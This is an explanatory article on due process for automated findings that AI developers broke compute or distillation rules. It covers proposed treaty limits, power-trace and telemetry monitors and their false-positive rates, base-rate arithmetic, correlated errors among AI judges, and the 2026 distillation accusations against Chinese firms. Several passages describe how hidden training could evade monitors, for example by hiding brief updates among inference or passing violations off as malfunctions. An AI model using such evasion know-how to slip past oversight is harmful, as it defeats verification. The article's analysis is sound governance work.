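# Due process and the right to contest automated findings of AI development violations

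## What would an automated finding of an AI development violation be?

An automated finding of an AI development violation is a monitor's output indicating that someone probably broke a rule about how AI may be built, issued before any person or body has ruled on it. The monitor may be a power meter with software behind it, a program that searches company records, or an AI model. The accused may be a researcher, a company or a state, and some will have broken no rule. Due process entitles the accused to learn of the accusation, see the evidence, answer it and appeal, either before a penalty or soon after it.

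No general treaty limits AI development today, and most of the systems for policing one have been proposed but not built. But narrower rules are already in force.

### The rules a developer could break

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Such a model counts as a "systemic risk", unless its maker can show otherwise, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, a measure of the size of a training run). A company whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Training a model this large is legal in Europe, but failing to notify, test or report is an offence.

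Export controls and terms of use restrict who may have the means to build AI. The United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with AI rules. Large-scale smuggling undermines those controls, and *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether regulators could respond by verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require such checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. It was still a bill in the US Congress in mid-November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported on it. Leading AI companies' terms of use, which are private contracts,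 forbid customers to train a competing model on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. A customer who does so breaks the contract even where no statute applies.

Proposed international limits go much further. A detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard AI far smarter than people as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would rest on a coalition led by the United States and China, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. These are its main limits on computing:

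| What a developer does | What the draft would impose |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | A ban |
| Trains an already trained model further, with more than 10^23 FLOP | A ban |
| Trains with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, below those bans | A report beforehand, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Trains with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Runs a cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips | Only at a declared and monitored site |

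Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at half their peak speed, these chips would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Someone with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore cross the lower threshold easily, but crossing the upper one would be slow. Even the upper threshold is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

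The draft also restricts research, whatever the amount of computing involved. It has four restricted categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, including methods that need far less computing
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or are built to evade the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would classify each research activity as "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". This boundary is much less precise than a count of operations. Drug discovery research stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities, but a researcher may not know in advance whether a result will do that. The draft therefore includes a channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body could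 immediately change the thresholds and the research boundaries for thirty days, without waiting for the member states.

### The monitors, built and unbuilt

AI companies already collect two kinds of monitoring material, though for other purposes. The first comes from classifiers, programs that sort a model's inputs and outputs. Many companies use them to catch misuse such as requests for help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that the coverage is complete. A company could use similar software to flag customers whose questions look like distillation. The second is the ordinary working record. Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments and computing jobs, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). That commentary proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only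 access to these records. AI agents would search them for possible violations, and people would review the results.

Instruments attached to hardware are at an earlier stage. The closest to a working device is a prototype described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software learned the pattern of that work and then flagged departures from it. The model on the chip had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The evidence is weaker for whole buildings. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which leaves a rhythm in the building's power draw. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026)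 wrote software to follow that rhythm, but they tested its detection only on simulated data.

Other designs rely on the data itself. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so an inspector could compare it with the declared work. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. Some chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues list security and software problems that must be solved before anyone could rely on these features for evidence against a state.

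A verifier could also rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call a tall order. Honest work may also fail to match, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently, and because some models process a question differently depending on which other questions are processed with it. Baker and colleagues describe fixes for both problems, but the company must adopt them before it does the work. Scher and Thiergart also raise the idea of a mutually trusted AI system that would examine secret material and disclose only its conclusion. This would depend on favourable progress in AI.

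In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they would be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Most designers do not expect machines to handle verification alone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included on-site inspectors, four included instruments outside the chip and three included rerunning.

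### One case, from signal to penalty

Suppose an agreement like the MIRI draft is in force. A cloud company has declared a hall of 2,000 chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. One night its engineers do no training but run a bulk test of a finished model, sending thousands of questions through all the chips in step.

The case begins with a signal, the raw reading from the power meter, which can be misleading. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may produce a power cycle like that of training because it repeats the same synchronised steps. Hardware can also add its own cycles. On a single Nvidia A100 chip, they measured one that came from the card's power management, not from training.

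The next step is a flag, a single alert from the monitor. Whether the software raises one depends on the recordings it uses as a reference for normal activity. When Kimpson used a reference recording that contained only text generation, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Idling was a declared activity, but the recording didn't include it. In another check, a monitor using references recorded over about four minutes flagged an average of 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The inspectors at the imagined company recorded ordinary customer traffic but no bulk test, so the software flags the test.

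To turn the flag into a finding, a person or a program must conclude that the unusual activity was probably forbidden. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip's work differed from its declaration. Training and non-AI work received similar scores, and the monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. The amount of training also matters under the draft agreement, and the rhythm of the chip's power use does not reveal it. If the software treats the undeclared test as an illegal training run, it produces a false positive, a finding against someone who did not break the rule. The company may still have broken a lesser rule by not declaring the test. How often false positives occur depends partly on the base rate, the share of checked cases in which a violation actually occurred.

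The next step is attribution, which means deciding who or what caused the anomaly, and whether the cause was intent, accident or a technical fault. The company's engineers ran the test, but a customer, an intruder or a bad sensor could have left a similar trace. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have a legitimate explanation. Under the draft agreement, however, unauthorised development beyond its training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That clause shifts the burden of proof on intent from the accuser to the accused. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, though a company might refuse simply to protect its customers' secrets.

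The penalty is the last stage, but it may take effect before the earlier stages are finished. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response that starts with a request for clarification and a closer investigation. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the company switch off its chips during the inquiry. They also allow for imposing a penalty in part, or with some probability, so that nobody can hide a serious breach in a series of doubtful ones. Under the MIRI draft, chips must be switched off whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use, and the monitoring equipment may include a remote switch to do this. Such a shutdown is an interim measure, a restriction imposed before the case is decided. The cloud company could lose the use of 2,000 chips the same night, before anyone has established who did what.

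### What each accused stands to lose

A researcher faces the most personal risk. The MIRI draft leaves penalties for forbidden research to each country, which must make them proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as precedent. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. The researcher may also have the weakest defence, since the employer usually holds the logs that would clear them.

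A company stands to lose computing time, customers and money. Even if it is cleared, the investigation may expose its trade secrets. A state risks sanctions, exposure of its military or intelligence computing and, under the draft's most severe enforcement measures, action by other countries to disrupt its AI projects. These interests can conflict, because a government under suspicion has a reason to blame a company, and the company has a reason to blame an employee.

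### What the accused would be owed

Due process has six parts. The first is notice: the cloud company must learn what the finding is and which rule it supposedly broke, early enough to respond. It also needs access to the evidence (here, the power trace, the reference recording and the software's settings) and a hearing where it can give its own account. The decider must be impartial, which seems to exclude both the monitor's maker and a rival state acting alone. The decider must also give the company reasons tied to the evidence and the rule. An appeal lets a different body correct the result. The standard of proof, which is how certain the decider must be before ruling against the company, underlies all six parts. Ordering a shutdown may require a much higher standard than asking the company a question.

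Governments have failed at the simplest of these. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that some US states used algorithms to make decisions about people without notifying them of the decision, adequately explaining it or telling them how to appeal.

Contestability is the practical ability of the accused to challenge a finding and have it changed. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from explanation. An explanation describes how a system reached its decision, whereas a challenge concerns whether the decision followed the relevant rules. An accurate explanation that the power draw rose and fell about once a second for three hours would not help the cloud company, because its objection is that a bulk test is not training.

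Human review is different from a chance to contest the finding. An official might look at the same trace, see the same rhythm and confirm the finding in good faith without asking the company for its job records. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats these as separate safeguards. Lyons and colleagues point out that where the GDPR permits certain fully automated decisions about individuals, it grants the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Those rights belong to individuals, so a company or a state could not invoke them on its own behalf.

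To contest the finding, the cloud company would need a reviewer who can consider new evidence and cancel the result. It would also need good records. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that the operator of a contestable system must keep the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the exact version of the software from the time of the decision. If the monitor has learned from new data since it raised the alarm, a reviewer who runs the current version is checking different software.

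## Have AI developers already been accused this way?

AI developers have faced accusations that partly fit this description. In 2026, American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of distillation, which means training on American models' answers. Anthropic, the main accuser, used software to look for suspicious traffic, but people decided whom to name. The rule at issue was mostly a private contract, not a limit on AI development. The dispute is still the closest real case because the accusers held the main evidence and acted on it without any outside ruling.

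### Anthropic's report of February

On 23 February, the American company Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China, though it called distillation itself a legitimate and widely used method. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

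| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it made the link |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans |

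Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", and says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own systems. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has built automated classifiers to find suspicious patterns across requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic does not make clear whether the classifiers or its staff first noticed these campaigns, and it gives no error rate for the classifiers.

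Anthropic said it was publishing the report to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published totals, descriptions and one prompt that approximates the real ones. An outsider could compare MiniMax's product plans with Anthropic's account, but could not check the traffic without the logs.

A defence would need those logs. Anthropic reports that one network of more than 20,000 accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests, but does not explain how it kept these out of its totals. Request data may also show who used Claude but not what they did with the answers. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* describes a meeting in April at which a Moonshot engineer said that the team had switched to writing software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Doing so from China would break Anthropic's access rules and could produce a lot of traffic from Moonshot's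 staff, but it is not distillation. Anthropic says that the volume and structure of the requests differed from normal use, but only someone with the logs could confirm that.

### The government's accusations

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum about distillation. It alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. A memorandum of this kind does not create an offence for foreign companies. But it committed the government to sharing intelligence about distillation with American AI companies, according to The Next Web, so any new evidence would go to the accusers. The State Department then sent a cable accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.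 Anthropic had already accused the same three companies.

ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that the White House did not answer a request for details, so outsiders could not tell what part automated detection had played or whether the government had any evidence of its own. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* suggests that Anthropic was at least partly responsible for bringing the issue to the government's attention. If officials were relying on Anthropic's logs, they were repeating its accusation without confirming it. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander".

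The next accusation was more specific. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which on several tests came close to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced widely available model. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, the chip allegation concerns US export rules, while the distillation allegation concerns the American companies' terms of service.

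Kratsios published no evidence for either allegation and did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Outsiders could check only K3 itself. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, supported the accusation in a post about "IP theft and industrial espionage". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's own, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

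On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation from three companies to six, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the three US security agencies alleged that all six had broken American companies' terms of use, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic had accused Alibaba earlier in the year, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts.

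The agencies also listed the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had supposedly distilled, though they cited no logs or other source for the lists. The lists at least gave the companies specific claims to answer, and outsiders can check some of them against public dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The claim can be true only if the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models and are using "mid-2025" loosely. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so it is unclear which access rule Moonshot would have broken by using it.

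### The replies

Moonshot's denial came before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, rejected the talk of distillation in an interview with Chinese state media on 20 July, according to Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. Moonshot did not respond when CyberScoop and The Next Web asked about Kratsios's more detailed claims.

China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the American accusations and threats of sanctions had no evidence or legal basis and applied a double standard. It argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the leading American ones for distillation to explain them, and that some already led the world. It also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models for their own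 research and training. It ended by asking for more dialogue on AI.

The complaint about evidence was fair criticism of Kratsios's post, which contained none, but less fair to Anthropic, which had given figures and outlined its method but had not provided the data needed to test them.

The legal argument also has some force. Colville cites the commentator Kevin Xu, who points out that US law does not count distillation as theft of intellectual property. Officials who called it theft were therefore alleging more than a breach of contract. But the argument does not apply to the chips, because export controls are law.

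As for the double standard, American developers trained their own models largely on other people's material from the open internet. CyberScoop notes that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits accuse them of doing so almost entirely without consent or payment. That may weaken their moral position, but it doesn't affect whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms. The ministry's counter-accusation has the same weakness as Kratsios's post, because the ministry named no American company and published no evidence.

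The main technical objection is that Moonshot did not have enough time to distill Fable. Fable had been public for only about 15 days before K3 appeared, partly because it had spent a period under US export controls (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called the timeline "unconvincing" and said distillation alone would not explain K3's performance. Liu reports that most analysts found the accusation unlikely.

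This is a strong objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and its training data reportedly ends in early 2026. But developers usually finish a model with a much shorter round of training, and two weeks might be enough to collect Fable's answers for that. The objection also does not apply to older Claude models, which had been available much longer.

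### The case that distillation happened

Part of the evidence is that K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time, according to *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a personal blog post by ignacyr. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's answers, but not that those answers came from Fable. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, also sometimes called itself Claude in January, before Fable was available, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

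The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model, but not from frontier models such as Fable. Colville reports the test but not its method. The test is probably the most useful outside evidence in the case, because it did not depend on Anthropic's logs. It supports the general accusation of distillation but contradicts Kratsios's specific one.

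Others do suspect that K3 was trained on Fable's answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi called distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story", though not close to all of it, and thought that much of it probably came from Fable. The post reproduces an argument that K3's weakness at cybersecurity points to Fable, because Fable refuses such tasks and a model trained on its answers would have few examples to learn from. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* similarly treats K3's poor results in cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation. This evidence is thin, because a developer could also have left cybersecurity out of the training data.

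There is also evidence about Chinese developers more generally. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found Chinese organisations using American models' output to train domestic rivals. Outsiders can read the papers and patents, but not Anthropic's logs.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) offers similar evidence about Z.AI. It cites an anonymous source who said the company's next flagship model is late partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. If the source is right, Z.AI had been counting on distillation. Neither report establishes what Moonshot did.

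It therefore seems likely that K3 learned from Claude's answers. There is much weaker evidence that those answers came from Fable, or that Moonshot collected them covertly and on a large scale. Colville notes that people on the model-sharing site Hugging Face openly market datasets of Fable's answers for distillation. A developer could download one and train on Fable's answers without opening an account with Anthropic.

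Someone would have to compare Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data to find out. Moonshot released K3's weights, the finished model's parameters, but not its training datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Each company holds part of the evidence and has commercial reasons to keep it secret.

### The penalties so far

The US government has threatened to punish distillation by adding companies to the Entity List, which would stop them from receiving American technology without a Commerce Department licence. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation attacks and authorise sanctions against them. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". But by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese model company over distillation, according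 to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Two of the accused were nearly put on the US blacklist, or had a subsidiary put on it, for other reasons. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US government departments approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The ground for listing DeepSeek was help to China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). DeepSeek stayed off the list more because of diplomacy than because of any answer it gave.

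In late November the government listed Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, along with six other companies. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

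Other restrictions required no finding against anyone. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before Chinese companies can access large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times. Anthropic added new technical barriers to distillation in October.

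### What process the accused received

The accused companies received a limited form of notice, since they could read about the accusations on a company blog, on X and in a government advisory. The February report and the September advisory named companies and the rules they had supposedly broken, but the April memorandum named nobody. Anthropic does not mention asking the three companies for their side before it published.

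For each company it accused, Anthropic explained how it had linked the traffic to its source. Kratsios gave a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. None of the accusers published the underlying records, so the accused could deny the claims but could not check the evidence.

None of these steps included a hearing before a neutral body. Statements to the press were a poor substitute because nobody had to respond to them. The accusers were not impartial either. Anthropic ran the monitor, was the alleged victim and competes with the companies it named. The officials who repeated the charge work for a government trying to keep its lead over China in AI. Even the Entity List decision about Apex came from a committee of US government departments.

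No one stated a standard of proof either. Anthropic had "high confidence", Kratsios had "information", and the Commerce Department needed only a "significant risk". These phrases may describe very different amounts of evidence. Apex at least has a formal decision to contest, but a company accused only in a blog post or an advisory has no ruling to appeal and no procedure for getting the accusation withdrawn.

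Customers whom nobody has named have the weakest protection. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter" their models' answers when they suspect distillation. This is an interim measure, imposed on suspicion alone, and it works only if the customer does not notice. The agencies also suggested watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but an honest business with a large job might do the same. If a monitor flagged that business by mistake, the business would get worse answers without learning it was under suspicion, so it would have no reason to complain.

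## How often would an automated monitor accuse the innocent?

If violations are rare, even a very accurate monitor would flag more innocent parties than guilty ones. This arithmetic applies to any kind of monitor. A real monitor's accuracy is much less certain, because the published tests cover only single chips, small groups of chips or simulated data centres.

### Why most flags could be wrong

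Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 workloads (jobs that run on AI chips), and 10 of them break a rule. The monitor flags 95% of violations and 0.1% of honest workloads. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 violations and about 100 of the 99,990 honest workloads, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

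chance that a flag is right = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example b is 0.0001, d is 0.95 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.087. It is easy to confuse this figure with the false-positive rate. The monitor clears 99.9% of honest workloads, but that doesn't make a flagged company 99.9% likely to be guilty. The answer depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violations per 100,000 workloads | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
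|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 99 | 91% |

Nobody knows which row would describe a real agreement. The more an agreement deterred cheating, the closer it would move to the top row and the less reliable a flag would be. Lower limits on computing would also put more innocent sites under suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, hidden facilities look more like ordinary buildings and the number of candidate buildings grows. They also expect more actors to become capable of a violation, so the base rate could rise or fall.

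The absolute number of false flags could also be large. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya expects a system for policing an agreement between rival states to screen millions of workloads a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, every million honest workloads would produce 1,000 false flags.

### Whether a second check would help

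One remedy is to check every flagged workload with a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 9 of the 9.5 true flags and only 0.1 of the 100 false ones. About 99% of the workloads that both monitors flag would be real violations.

Nearly all of that improvement depends on the assumption that the two monitors err independently. If the second monitor instead repeated half of the first one's false positives, perhaps because both misclassify bulk tests as training, both monitors would still flag about 50 legitimate workloads, and only about 15% of the double flags would be correct.

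AI models might do some of this checking, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

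Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r). The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. If the false positives of the two imagined monitors were correlated at 0.39, the second monitor would repeat about 39% of the first one's false positives, and about 19% of the flags raised by both would be correct. This calculation is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges erred on about a third of the items, far more often than the imagined monitors do.

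*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models in these tests are older than today's best, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

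On legal questions, which are closer to applying a rule, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with the typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of these experiments involved monitoring AI development, but they make it unsafe to treat agreement between AI models as independent confirmation.

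Adding a check that uses a different kind of evidence may help more than adding another model. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. An engineer at the cloud company from the earlier example could explain the bulk test in an interview, whereas two models analysing the same power trace would detect the same rhythm. But separate layers can still share a source of error. If the company forgot to declare the test, every layer that compares activity with the declaration will show a mismatch.

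### The error rates measured so far

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic compared with published tests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. The classifier judged 30 seconds of readings at a time. Across nine types of chip, it caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

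In that test, 97% of the classifier's flags were right, but well over half of the runs were training runs. With the same error rates, a classifier screening 100,000 workloads that included 10 violations would raise about 3,060 false flags and 10 true ones, so only about one flag in 310 would be right.

A probe outside the chip gave similar accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sorted five-second recordings of one H200 chip's current into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their detector was less reliable when small, brief model updates were hidden among ordinary inference. A version hardened against other disguises detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power each update leaves raised detection to at least 98%. They had set the rule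 so that no honest recording in their collection would trigger it. When they set it using only some of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest, it caused extra false alarms.

Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors on workloads from a different AI model. The hardened detector caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with honest inference, but it also labelled every recording of honest prompt reading as training. The other detector mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three training runs. So good accuracy on one set of workloads was a poor guide to who would be accused on another.

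Kimpson's own monitor did better, though it had the advantage of having learned the permitted work on the same chip it was monitoring. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the five-second windows in which the chip was generating text, and 0.1% of those in which it was idle. It raised an alarm only when three out of five successive windows were suspicious, which happened once in 8.8 hours of permitted use. But the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included only 28 minutes of text generation, which passed without an alarm but were too few to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, if each of the cloud company's 2,000 chips had its own monitor, inspectors would face more than 5,000 false alarms a day.

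For whole buildings, the available figures come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues report that their software detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them, so the software would falsely flag an honest site about three times a day.

The software reduces false accusations by combining the scores from many windows before accusing anyone. It compares each window's score with those of 5,000 windows from simulated honest sites and converts its rank into a multiplier for a running total. An average window multiplies the total by about 0.7, and a window more suspicious than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. An alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. If the method's assumptions hold, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching that total, however long the monitoring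 lasts. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated honest days.

One of those assumptions is that honest windows are independent. A real site's false alarms could be linked, for example by background activity that continues for weeks. Facility-scale power measurements are proprietary, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for a working AI data centre.

Some false positives would be systematic. Baker and colleagues discuss "compute accounting", in which a verifier estimates how many operations a site could have done and asks the operator to account for them. To avoid missing hidden work, the verifier might assume that the chips were used very efficiently, for example that useful work took up 60% of their theoretical capacity. If an honest company achieved only 50%, a sixth of the expected work would seem to be missing, and repeating the calculation would give the same result.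 Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what is achievable in practice and helping the company to reach it.

### The attribution problem

Once a monitor has found a real anomaly, someone still has to work out what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. In Cankaya's design, network taps record the traffic between chips. The company keeps the records and gives the verifier only a hash of each one, a short code that changes if the record changes. The verifier later picks records at random for checking in a secure environment. If a record doesn't match its hash, the company may have altered it to hide a violation, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case.

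Excusing every anomaly would weaken deterrence. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography, which says that a party that wants to keep its cheating secret is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a company would gain 5 units by cheating and lose 10 if caught, and the chance of detection is 95%. The expected loss is 9.5, so the company is deterred. If it can pass off 60% of detected violations as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 3.8 and cheating becomes worthwhile.

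Cankaya predicts that an agreement would quickly collapse if it treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya also cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

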